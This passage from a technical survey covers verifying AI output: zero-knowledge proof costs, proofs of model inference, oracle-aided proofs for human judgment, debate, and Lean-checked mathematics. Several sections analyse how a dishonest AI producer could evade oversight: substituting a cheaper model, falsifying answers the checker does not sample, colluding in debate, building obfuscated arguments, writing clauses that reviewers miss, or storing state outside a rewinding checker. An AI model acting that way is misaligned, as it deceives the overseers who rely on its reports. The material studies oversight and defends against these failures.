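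The card also costs more per hour than the core. Axiom's figure of about one cent per block, with 16 cards working for an average of 4.4 seconds, implies roughly 50 cents an hour for each card. If a processor core costs 5 cents an hour, proving a program costs about 2,000 times as much as running it.

This ratio varies greatly between tasks. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) measured a program that searches for good share portfolios. Evaluating the portfolios took 17% of the time in an ordinary run but 74% of the steps in the zkVM, which has no hardware for decimal arithmetic and imitates it with many simpler instructions. Hashing fell from 40% of the time to 0.4% of the steps. For the same ordinary running time, evaluating portfolios therefore produced nearly 500 times as many steps to prove as hashing did.

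Small tasks also take a minimum amount of time to prove. *Prezta* (2026) uses a zkVM called RISC Zero to prove that a server applied its access rules correctly. On 16 virtual processors, each proof took about 14 or 28 seconds, because the system pads every run to a standard length. Producers can shrink such a proof to 256 bytes by generating a second proof that the first is valid, which takes more time.

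Ethereum doesn't yet depend on these proofs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that a trial on an Ethereum test network had generated more than 36,000 proofs by late October, while the nodes that vote on blocks still executed every transaction themselves.

### Proofs of neural-network inference

A company that sells access to a large language model could secretly answer some questions with a smaller, cheaper one. To rule this out, it can publish a commitment to the model's weights and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The weights can remain secret.

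*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system for proving language-model inference, on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion weights. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and checking the 183-kilobyte proof took 2.4 seconds. A modern graphics card runs one pass through a model of this size in well under a second, so proving was at least several hundred times slower than running the model. Proving would take far longer for the largest current models.

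*NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait for a proof by splitting the work. The producer runs the model once and publishes a hash of the values that pass between each layer and the next. Separate machines then prove that each layer turned its input into its output, and the hashes link the proofs together. The wait depends on the slowest layer rather than the sum of all the layers, but the total work is no smaller. Each layer's proof was about 6.9 kilobytes, but the tests only went up to layers 768 values wide, the width of the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019.

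The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* avoids most of the proving. The producer puts every intermediate value of the run into a Merkle tree, which took 5.8 milliseconds. The checker then picks a path through the network, and the producer opens the values and weights needed to recompute the neurons on that path. This took about 3.4 megabytes of data and 12 milliseconds of checking.

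But if a producer alters one neuron, a random path will probably miss it. This spot-check is better suited to catching a producer that substituted a different model, since almost every neuron would then have the wrong value.

Producers can also prove how they trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such a system for language models. Users can check the proof with a far smaller budget for graphics cards than the producer's.

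All these proofs show only that a calculation was done correctly. If a language model gives a false answer, the producer can still attach a valid proof that the model gave it.

### When proving pays

Suppose a computation produces an artifact of n units at a cost of p per unit. Proving costs k times as much as producing, and the checker would otherwise spend r on reading each unit. Reading everything costs rn. Proving costs kpn, plus a small amount for checking the proof that hardly depends on n. For a long artifact, proving is therefore cheaper when

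r > kp.

Expert checking in Huang and colleagues' study cost about $8.30 per claim. With k at 2,000, a proof is cheaper than the expert if the computation behind a claim costs less than about 0.4 cents, enough for five minutes on a processor core. Many statistics in a typical report could be computed within that limit, but the proof is a substitute for the expert only if readers already trust the data and the program.

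However, r has to be the cost of the cheapest way to get the same assurance, and for a computation that is often a second run. A checker with the data, the program and a computer can repeat the work for p per unit. The condition then becomes p > kp, which is false whenever k is above 1. So a single checker should ask for a proof only when it can't rerun the computation itself, for example because the data is private, the model's weights are secret or its device is too slow.

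Proofs are also worthwhile when many people want to check the same result. If N checkers would each rerun the computation, one proof replaces N runs and takes less computation overall when N is greater than k. With 10,000 nodes and a k of 2,000, a proof of each Ethereum block would replace repeated execution that takes five times as much computation as the proof. For a report with three readers, N is far too small.

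Proofs of language-model inference look much worse by this measure. Huang and colleagues' automatic verifier cost $1.16 per claim. If a producer ran that verifier on its own report and wanted to prove it had done so honestly, each proof would cost $580 even with k at only 500, while an expert could check the claim for $8.30. Proving would be cheaper than the expert only if k fell below about 7. The proof also wouldn't correct any of the verifier's mistakes.

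### Who pays

The producer bears nearly all of the cost, and the checkers get the savings. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) therefore set limits on the hardware needed to prove a block, which should cost at most $100,000 and draw at most 10 kilowatts. If only a few large companies could afford to prove blocks, they could decide whose transactions to include.

Providing a proof takes an honest producer as much work as it would take a dishonest one, so the honest producer needs an incentive, such as a higher price or a rule that requires proofs. The work is easiest to justify when one proof serves many users. For example, a program needs to be compiled with a proof only once per version, however many people install it.

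Producers can cut their costs by combining proofs with spot-checks. Suppose a company commits to a record of every run of its model, then has to prove one run in 1,000, which the checker picks at random. With k at 2,000, the proofs triple the company's computing costs, whereas proving every run would multiply them by 2,001. But a single dishonest run has only a 0.1% chance of being caught, so the penalty has to exceed 1,000 times the gain to deter cheating, and it has the same limits as any other deterrent.

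### The proximity-gap conjectures

The soundness of systems based on FRI depends on a secure hash function and on a mathematical statement called a proximity gap. For years, many systems relied on an unproven version of that statement.

If a Reed–Solomon code has codewords four times as long as its messages, no string is further than about 75% from the code, because some polynomial always fits a quarter of the positions. Mathematicians had proved that proximity gaps hold up to a distance of 50%. With only that result, a false proof passes the check at each random position with probability 1/2, so the checker needs 128 positions for 128 bits of security, ignoring some smaller sources of error. If the gaps hold up to 75%, the probability falls to 1/4 and 64 positions are enough. Many designers assumed the gaps hold up to 75% so that they could use shorter proofs.

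In late 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several conjectures of this type, including ones behind FRI and its successors. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) proved that for certain codes the gaps fail just below the maximum distance, by a margin that shrinks as 1/log n. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might really have 80. These results didn't give attackers a practical way to forge proofs, but they removed part of the reason for believing that forgery was infeasible.

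In September 2026, Jeronimo (2026) proved in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* that the gaps hold up to any *fixed* margin below the maximum. In the example, the limit could be 70%, and the checker would then need 74 positions, nearly as few as under the original conjecture. Jeronimo extended a method that Brakensiek and others had published shortly before, and he calls his exchanges with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro crucial to the main results. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) gives a simpler account of both proofs.

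Deployed systems can't use this theorem yet. It applies only to sufficiently long codewords, and the code's arithmetic must use a range of numbers larger than some power of the codeword's length. Jeronimo gives no competitive value for that power.

Designers can also avoid the conjectures by reading more positions. Kadianakis set zkVM teams a target of 100 bits of *provable* security by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes. OpenVM already has 100 bits. For most other systems of this kind, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) says that the 128-bit guarantee "holds in full only if the conjectures do". The post invites people to use their AI agents to try to raise the proven figure for one standard code, with the Lean proof checker checking every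 submission.

### Attacks found by AI

Some of the shortest proofs, including the 256-byte ones, rely on elliptic curves instead of hash functions alone. They are secure only if nobody can efficiently solve the *discrete logarithm problem*, which is to work out how many times someone added a point on the curve to itself. A large quantum computer could solve it, and it may also be easier for ordinary computers than cryptographers assumed. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the hypothesis that deciding 3-SAT takes exponential time. If those results are right, they also give an algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves that takes less than exponential time. Bafna and colleagues' lower bound on approximating 3-SAT would also lose its basis.

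On December 2, 2026, three US government agencies urged organisations to move faster to cryptography that resists quantum computers. *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) reports that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to existing systems. But several blockchains have brought forward their plans, and Solana is aiming for March 2027.

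Builders of proof systems are making the same change. In October, Microsoft Research announced Magnetar, a general-purpose system designed to resist quantum computers (Setty, 2026, *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs*). In November, LayerZero added a prover based on hash functions to a system that already had one based on lattices (Chowdhary, 2026, *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*). Both approaches rely on problems thought to be hard for quantum computers, and the company can switch if one of the two assumptions fails.

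If a cryptographic assumption is broken, proofs that a checker accepted earlier remain good evidence, unless the producer already knew of the attack. Old encrypted messages are more vulnerable, because anyone who recorded them can read them once an attack appears. Someone who receives an old proof after the attack is public needs to be sure that it was produced before then.

Software errors can also let a producer forge proofs, even when the mathematics is sound. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a flaw that their AI auditor found in one of OpenVM's libraries. The library accepted a value from the producer without checking that it was the right kind, so a dishonest producer could "prove" false equations between points on elliptic curves. The flaw was not in OpenVM's core proof system, and the company fixed the library. Until then, programs that used the library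 were vulnerable to forged proofs.

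## Does any of this work when correctness depends on human judgment?

Suppose a language model drafts a contract of 1,000 passages, and the contract is good only if an experienced lawyer would accept every one. A zkVM can prove that a program ran correctly on the text, but nobody has a program that computes what the lawyer would accept, so no proof system can cover the part of the check that depends on the lawyer's judgment.

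Theorists treat the lawyer as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions but whose inner workings are hidden. It takes a question such as "Is passage 12 acceptable?" and returns yes or no. In the theory, the same question always gets the same answer, which real lawyers can't guarantee. A laboratory test or a web search can also be an oracle. An *oracle-aided computation* is an ordinary program that queries the oracle and may use earlier answers to choose later questions. For the contract, the program queries the oracle about each passage and accepts if every answer is yes.

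The producer claims that the program accepts. The checker can ask the lawyer questions, but the goal is to ask far fewer than 1,000.

### Why the algebra breaks

PCPs turn the steps of a computation into equations between polynomials and test them at random points. For example, a step that outputs 1 only if the bits x and y are both 1 becomes the product xy. This product is also defined for values that bits can't take, such as x = 7 and y = 12. The checker depends on such points because a false equation fails at nearly all of them.

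The lawyer has no formula to extend in this way. A contract with two passages, numbered 0 and 1, has no passage 10 to ask about. If we write yes as 1 and no as 0, we could invent an answer by drawing a straight line through the two real answers, a₀ and a₁, which gives 10a₁ − 9a₀ at position 10. Calculating this value takes both answers. With 1,000 passages, the value at a random point generally depends on all 1,000 answers, so the checker would have to ask every question before it could test anything.

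A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees still hold when the producer, the checker and the computation can all query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Many of the best-known results don't relativize. For example, the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single producer can convince a fast checker of the result of any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory. Chang and others proved in the 1990s that the theorem fails when all three can query a random oracle.

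Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposed the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues take this rule as a starting point. Irving and Marshall intend it for settings where a person, or something equally opaque, does the judging. They haven't exactly defined a non-relativizing result, and they would welcome an application that broke the rule, since non-relativizing methods are often stronger. They add that relativizing isn't enough to make a result relevant, because an oracle that everyone can query represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's intuition.

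### One decisive answer among many

Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, studied PCPs for computations that consult an oracle. They were interested in hash functions rather than human judges, and wanted to know whether engineers needed to design special ones that PCPs handle well. Without an oracle, a checker can use a PCP to verify a computation of t steps in time that grows only as a power of log t, plus the time to read the input. They showed that with a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin flips, some computations of t steps have no PCP that a checker can verify in time growing more slowly than t. If the claim is that some hidden piece of evidence exists, the number of proof symbols the checker reads can't grow more slowly than t either, even if the checker is allowed to run for much longer than the computation.

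Practical systems use arguments instead of PCPs, so this result left open the possibility that cryptography could help. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) ruled that out for random oracles. For some computations of t steps, no argument lets the number of questions the checker asks grow more slowly than t. This holds even if the checker can question the producer and the argument is very long.

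The reason is the single-error argument again. Suppose the lawyer would reject passage 617 and accept the other 999. A dishonest producer runs the honest producer's program, but whenever the program needs the lawyer's verdict on passage 617, the producer supplies a yes. Its messages are then the same ones an honest producer would send if the lawyer accepted passage 617, so by completeness the checker has to accept them. The checker can detect the lie only by asking the lawyer about passage 617, and a checker that asks about 50 random passages misses it 95% of the time.

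This lie takes no more computing to produce than an honest proof. The producer doesn't need to break a commitment or find a collision, because it commits to a false answer at the start and never changes it.

These theorems rule out methods that work for every oracle, but human judgments are much more predictable than coin flips. Chiesa and Liu point out that if a checker could learn the oracle from a few questions, it could replace the oracle with a program that imitates it and use an ordinary PCP. For the contract, this would mean training a model on the lawyer's past decisions and proving that the model accepts every passage. But this wouldn't prove that the lawyer would accept every passage, because the model could wrongly accept a bad one.

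### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the limit by excluding computations that depend on a few answers. A computation is *ε-robust* on an input if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output.

Suppose the program accepts the contract if the lawyer would accept at least 900 of the 1,000 passages. If the lawyer would accept only 830, the producer has to falsify at least 70 answers, or 7%, to claim that the contract passes. A checker that asks the lawyer about 42 randomly chosen passages finds a false answer at least 95% of the time. But if the lawyer would accept 895 passages, five false answers are enough, and the checker misses all five 81% of the time. Assuming robustness means assuming that no such borderline contracts will come up.

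For a simple count like this one, the checker could estimate the result from its own sample, without any help from the producer. It needs help when the program does something more complicated with the answers. Chen and colleagues begin with programs that choose all their questions in advance:

1. The producer writes a record of every question and answer.
2. An interactive proof of proximity shows that the record is close to one that would make the program accept. To finish it, the checker needs to read a few entries of the record.
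3. The producer sends those entries, and the checker puts the same questions to the oracle to confirm the answers.
4. A second interactive proof shows that these are the questions the program would really have asked. Since the questions depend only on the input, this proof doesn't involve the oracle.

The last step fails if later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the program might ask a follow-up question about every passage that the lawyer calls ambiguous. To confirm that a follow-up question is the right one, the checker needs information about the first round of answers, so it runs another proof of proximity on that round. But this proof shows only that the first round is close to *some* suitable record. Several records may be close enough, and the producer could switch between them depending on what the checker reads.

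To prevent this, the producer sends a checksum of each round at the beginning, a short value chosen so that nearby records have different checksums. Only one of the nearby records can match it, so the producer can't switch between them. With d rounds of questions, the checker needs about d/ε judgments, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The checker also has to read the producer's messages, whose length is proportional to the product of ε, the number of questions in the whole computation, the number of rounds, and the length of the longest chain of steps. A second protocol uses cryptography to shorten these messages. The producer commits to the record with a Merkle tree and gives a succinct argument that it knows a record that matches the commitment and makes the program accept. The checker then asks the producer to open about 1/ε random entries and puts those questions to the oracle. The number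 of messages is fixed, however many rounds of questions the computation has.

Robustness is harder to satisfy when later questions depend on earlier answers. A single false answer near the start can change which questions the program asks next, so that all the later answers are true but concern the wrong questions. Chen and colleagues count this as one changed answer. A program is therefore unlikely to be robust if it uses the lawyer's first answer to decide which country's law applies and bases the rest of the review on that decision, even if it asks a thousand more questions.

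### Where the producer gets its answers

In these protocols, the honest producer needs the answer to every question, and the theory assumes it can ask the oracle as often as it likes. If the oracle is a lawyer, the lawyer still has to judge all 1,000 passages, even though the checker asks about only a few. The protocol reduces the lawyer's work only if the producer can predict most of the answers without asking, as a language model might.

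But an honest producer will then make some mistakes. Suppose it predicts the lawyer's answers correctly 99% of the time. Robustness can keep the 1% of wrong predictions from changing the verdict, but a checker that tests 42 answers and rejects after any mismatch will reject this producer's record 34% of the time. Acceptance sampling solves the same problem by allowing a few defects. If the checker tests 109 answers and tolerates up to three mismatches, it accepts this producer's record 98% of the time and still rejects a record with 7% false answers 95% of the time.

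### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one question and no robustness. It works when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which the checker can evaluate at any point.

The producer commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, and proves that the program accepts with these questions and answers. The checker picks a random point u, has the producer reveal G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle at G(u). The oracle's answer should equal F(u). If even one answer in the record is false, the oracle's answer at G(u), as a function of u, is a different low-degree polynomial from F, so the two disagree at almost every point.

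We can turn any database into an oracle of this kind by extending its entries to a polynomial, just as we drew a line through the lawyer's two answers. Somebody then has to evaluate that polynomial correctly at the checker's point, which generally involves every entry. A database's owner could do this, but a lawyer can't. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

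### Rewinding the model

When the producer is an AI model running on the checker's own computer, the checker can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a second question. The second answer can't depend on the first question, because the restored state doesn't contain it. Guan and colleagues use this method in place of a commitment.

The model first computes and stores an encoded record of the whole computation, including every answer from the oracle. To read each symbol of the record, the checker rewinds the model to the point just after it stored the record. The checker reads a few symbols this way to check that the record is close to the encoding of a valid run that produces the claimed output. It then picks about 1.8/ε of the oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers with the model's help, and asks the oracle the same questions to see whether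 the answers match. One run accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3, and the checker can repeat the procedure to lower that probability.

This protocol uses no cryptography and is sound even against a producer with unlimited computing power. In theory, the producer's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation, and the checker's work depends on the robustness and the lengths of the input and output. For most computations, the checker must first process a description of the program, but it can reuse the result for many inputs. The protocol fails if the model can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind, such as a file on another computer. An AI agent would therefore have to work without internet access during the check.

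### The rewinding experiment

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier as the judge. They trained it to recognise a handwritten digit from six of the image's nonzero pixels, and it was right for 59.4% of random selections. The computation gave the classifier many random selections from one image and output whether more than half of its guesses matched a proposed digit. Each selection was one question to the judge, and the number of questions ranged from 256 to about 67 million (2^26).

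They used 50 images and set the chance of accepting a false output below one in a trillion. The table gives median results for some of the sizes.

| Questions in the computation | Questions the checker asked | Time to run the computation directly | Checker's time, as a multiple | Producer's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 16,384 | 75 | 3.7 microseconds | 172 | 237 |
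| 1,048,576 | 76 | 238 microseconds | 4.0 | 65 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 953 microseconds | 1.2 | 61 |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 59 |

The checker used about 76 questions at every size because the robustness hardly changed. The median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32, meaning about 30% of the answers would have to change before any output changed. At the largest size, the computation used 840,000 times as many questions as the checker.

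The checker was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million questions, and at the larger sizes the producer took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. But the classifier had computed all its answers in advance, and looking up each one took about a quarter of a nanosecond. If each question instead took an expert 25 minutes, as in Huang and colleagues' study, the 76 questions would take about 32 hours and the smallest computation's 256 questions about 107 hours. With judges that slow, the total time would depend far more on the number of questions than on the milliseconds of computing.

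Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their test was easy. They chose images for which the computation gave the right digit and was at least 12.5% robust at the smallest size, so the experiment doesn't show that real tasks are robust. The questions were random, not chosen by an opponent to mislead the judge. And since the computation was a majority vote, the checker could have estimated the result without a producer by sampling about as many selections itself. The protocol would be useful for a computation that processed the answers further or used them to choose new questions, but they didn't test one. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the producer, although restoring a real model means copying its state.

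A second experiment, which had no judge, compared rewinding with a commitment. It used Flock, a fast proof system for evaluating many hashes at once, and replaced its Merkle trees with rewinding. The new producer was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. It didn't have to hash its messages or finish encoding the parts that the checker never read. It could also use 40 bits of security instead of 128, because a cheating producer can't retry in private.

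### Signed answers

If a single answer can decide the outcome, the lawyer can sign each answer instead. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses signatures to remove the oracle from the proof. The producer proves that it has a record of questions, answers and valid signatures that makes the program accept. This is an ordinary claim about data, so a standard succinct argument can prove it, and the checker doesn't have to ask the lawyer anything. To change the answer about passage 617, the producer would have to forge a signature.

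The checker has to trust the lawyer to sign only genuine opinions and to keep the key secret. The lawyer also has to judge every passage, because the producer can't use a predicted answer without a signature. Signing therefore doesn't reduce the human work needed for a new contract, but it lets other people rely on a completed review, which is valuable if a hundred companies are going to use the same contract.

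Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in confidential data. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes a set of laboratory tests, but won't reveal its structure. The possible results form a table with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test, and the company claims that some row contains only passes. A checker that never looks at that row can't tell whether it contains failures, but to look at it, the checker has to submit the molecule's structure to the laboratory. They used this argument to prove that for some computations with a random oracle, any sound protocol lets the checker learn a secret that supports the claim. This holds even if the checker has as much time as the computation takes, and also in a debate between two producers. If the laboratory signs its results, the producer can keep both the structure and the results hidden.

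### Proofs that keep up with a long task

An AI system might work on a task for weeks and consult people along the way. *Incrementally verifiable computation* lets the producer keep one short proof of all its work so far and update it after each step without revisiting earlier steps. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) extends this to computations that consult an oracle, under the standard assumption that a certain lattice problem is hard.

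Their first construction is for robust computations. Its robustness condition is weaker than Chen and colleagues' because only false claims have to require many wrong answers, while a true claim may depend on a single answer. But the condition applies to the state that each proof certifies as well as to the final output. A review might end with a robust average of 1,000 scores, even though one false answer could have changed its state after ten scores by a lot.

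The checker in this construction holds a secret key that determines which answers it will test, so only someone with the key can check the proof. Goldwasser and Kalai show that some such restriction is unavoidable. They consider systems in which anyone can check the proof by a fixed procedure, with public data much shorter than the input and far fewer questions than the computation needs. For every such system, some oracle lets an efficient producer get a false claim accepted with non-negligible probability, even when the claim is robust and concerns only a majority vote. If the producer can work out which answers the checker will test, it can put the false answers among the others.

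Signed answers remove both restrictions. Anyone can check the updated proof without a secret key or querying the oracle, even if the computation depends on a single answer. An auditor could check it years later, when the people who gave the answers are no longer available. As before, the drawback is that someone trustworthy must sign every answer the system uses.

### Debate

Another way to reduce the number of human judgments needed is to have a second AI model look for the false answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. One model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person with little time decides which is right. They showed that debate is as powerful as the single-producer proofs in IP = PSPACE, and that this remains true with any oracle.

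For the contract, the first model writes down an answer for every passage, and the second points to one it says is false. The checker then asks the lawyer about only that passage. If the lawyer would reject passage 617, an honest opponent that can predict this will point to it, so one judgment is enough even though the contract has 1,000 passages. In more complicated programs, the opponent names the first wrong entry in the record, and the checker either recomputes that step or asks the lawyer. Later work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras adapts debate to models with realistic limits on computing time.

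Debate can therefore handle computations that aren't robust, but it depends on the opponent. According to Chen and colleagues, both models must have the right incentives to debate and be equally capable, and one of them must be truthful. If both models are copies of one system whose goal is to get the contract passed, the second can leave the bad passage unchallenged. If the opponent is honest but has the same blind spot as the first model, neither will notice the passage.

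Beth Barnes described another problem in 2020. A dishonest model can build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which each step looks plausible and the flaw is extremely hard to find. The honest opponent may correctly reject the conclusion but be unable to identify a false step. The human judge then can't distinguish this argument from a sound one that the opponent wrongly rejects.

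Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with *prover–estimator debate*. The opponent, now called the estimator, assigns a probability to each step instead of having to find the flaw. The first model must then choose a step where it will challenge the estimate as wrong, and the debate continues with that step. If the first model can't locate the flaw either, it will struggle to show that any particular estimate is too low.

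This works only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion, which is similar to assuming robustness. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right doesn't meet this condition. If the steps are independent and each is 99.99% likely to be right, the whole chain has about a 90% chance of being right. At 99.9% per step, that chance drops to about 37%. An estimator would have to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9% at every step.

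UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, says that most real computations probably have at least one step where a mistake could ruin the whole result, such as the initial restatement of the problem. The theorems for prover–estimator debate allow for such steps but assume that everyone knows where they are, which is unrealistic for arguments in ordinary language. They also require the estimator to have more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an algorithm that takes exponential time.

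### Is human judgment robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when people are the judges. People make mistakes, so a verdict that a few different answers would overturn doesn't mean much. If the lawyer wrongly rejects 1% of good passages, a flawless contract of 1,000 passages has only a 0.004% chance of passing a test that requires 1,000 yeses. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer from several people.

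This is convincing for verdicts that average many judgments, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people find helpful. It is much less convincing for their own opening example, a contract in which every passage has to be correct. The lawyer's opinions may be noisy, but a clause that gives away the company's patents does the same damage however many other clauses are good. Guan and colleagues have a similar problem with their example of deciding from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken, since a single email might prove the offence.

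Repeating the questions makes the answers more reliable, but it doesn't make this kind of verdict robust. Suppose five lawyers judge each of 1,000 passages, giving 5,000 answers, and the majority decides each passage. To hide one bad passage, a producer has to falsify three answers. That is 0.06% of the total, compared with 0.1% with one lawyer, so the false answers are even harder to find by sampling.

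The questions could instead cover long, overlapping parts of the contract, so that one bad passage would change the answers to at least 10% of them. The checker could then find a false answer 95% of the time by testing 29 questions. But every passage must fall within at least 10% of the questions, so the average question covers at least a tenth of the contract. To answer 29 questions, the lawyer would read, on average, at least 2.9 times the length of the contract, which would take longer than reading it once.

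Redundancy also works poorly when people make the same mistakes. UK AISI notes that people's biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time. If most lawyers would overlook a cleverly worded clause, asking five of them will probably still give the wrong answer. A model that has learned what lawyers overlook could write such clauses deliberately, and every protocol here would accept them, because the oracle's answer counts as correct by definition.

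How much this matters depends on what the verdict is for. Chen and colleagues want to verify a contract to produce one training label, which is one of the many pieces of feedback a model learns from. With about 300 judgments, the checker can test whether at least 99% of the passages are acceptable, however long the contract is. That could be good enough for a training label, but a company about to sign the contract needs to know about the remaining 1%.

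## Which kinds of AI output can be checked this way now?

Much of what AI systems produce has at least one property that a program can check, though only a lawyer can say whether a contract's clauses are acceptable. How much such checks help depends on the kind of artifact.

| Artifact | Unit | Formal property | Are small errors tolerable? | What the producer adds | What people can leave unread |
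|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | One step | Each step follows from earlier ones | No | A version in a formal language | The steps, but not the statement or its definitions |
| Software | One instruction | Whatever the specification says | Rarely | A proof about one run, or about all runs | The code, as far as the specification reaches |
| Report or dataset | One claim or record | A few, such as correct totals | Often | A source for each claim | Most of the claims |
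| Record of training or inference | One step or answer | Re-running gives the recorded result | Sometimes | Saved states and inputs, fixed by a commitment | Most of the steps |

### Mathematical proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers that solve or partly solve 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

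The papers are much harder to read than to produce. A day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, could not read the paper that proves it without an AI model's help. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that several papers in his field were too vague for him to point to a specific flaw.

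OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign, the kind of single error that spot-checks usually miss. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof that Lean can check for about 42% of the papers, but not for any of the three it withdrew.

Lean's *kernel* is a small program that checks every step of a proof and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. The machine time therefore grows with the length of the proof, but it is still short. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that a new kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. A person who spent ten seconds on each of Mathlib's roughly two million lines would need more than 5,500 hours.

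The largest proofs strain ordinary computers. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he could compile the code only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean therefore still follows the linear rule but removes most of the human reading. This is possible because, as Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now*, the contents of a proof hardly matter once the statement is right, as long as the proof exists.

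### Compressing a Lean check

A succinct argument could also shorten the machine's part of the check. The producer runs a Lean checker inside a zkVM and proves that the checker accepted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *microLean and macroLean*, and also wrote a much simpler checker in a language designed for succinct proofs. The table shows their results for the theorem that n + m = m + n.

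| Method | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean alone | – | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 KB |
| Their simpler checker | 67 seconds | 576 milliseconds | 3.5 MB |
| A full Lean checker in a zkVM | 120 seconds | 135 milliseconds | 5.6 MB |
| The same, compressed further | 16 minutes | 276 milliseconds | 4 KB |

The compressed proof is 15 times smaller than the Lean file, but checking it takes about 100 times as long as running Lean. The compressed proof stays about the same size and takes about the same time to check when the theorem is longer, so it would save checking time for any Lean proof that takes more than about 0.3 seconds to check directly.

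The obstacle is the time the producer needs to generate a proof. Proving the check in the zkVM took about 46,000 times as long as the check itself. At that rate, a proof for all of Mathlib would take more than a year on the same hardware. The developers of *Ix*, a platform for such proofs, aim to certify the whole library with a proof of about one kilobyte that anyone can check in under 100 milliseconds. That might justify the computation for a library with many users. For a single paper, rerunning Lean takes less computation, and Wang and colleagues see secrecy as the main benefit, since the producer can show that it has a proof without revealing it.

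Neither version tells the checker whether the theorem in the Lean file is the one it cares about.

### Does Lean prove the theorem in the paper?

Buzzard illustrates the problem with two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would not accept any proof of it.

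People tend to notice a mistake that makes a theorem false, because nobody can finish the proof, but they tend to miss one that makes the theorem easier to prove. For example, if someone adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem becomes trivially true and Lean accepts a one-line proof.

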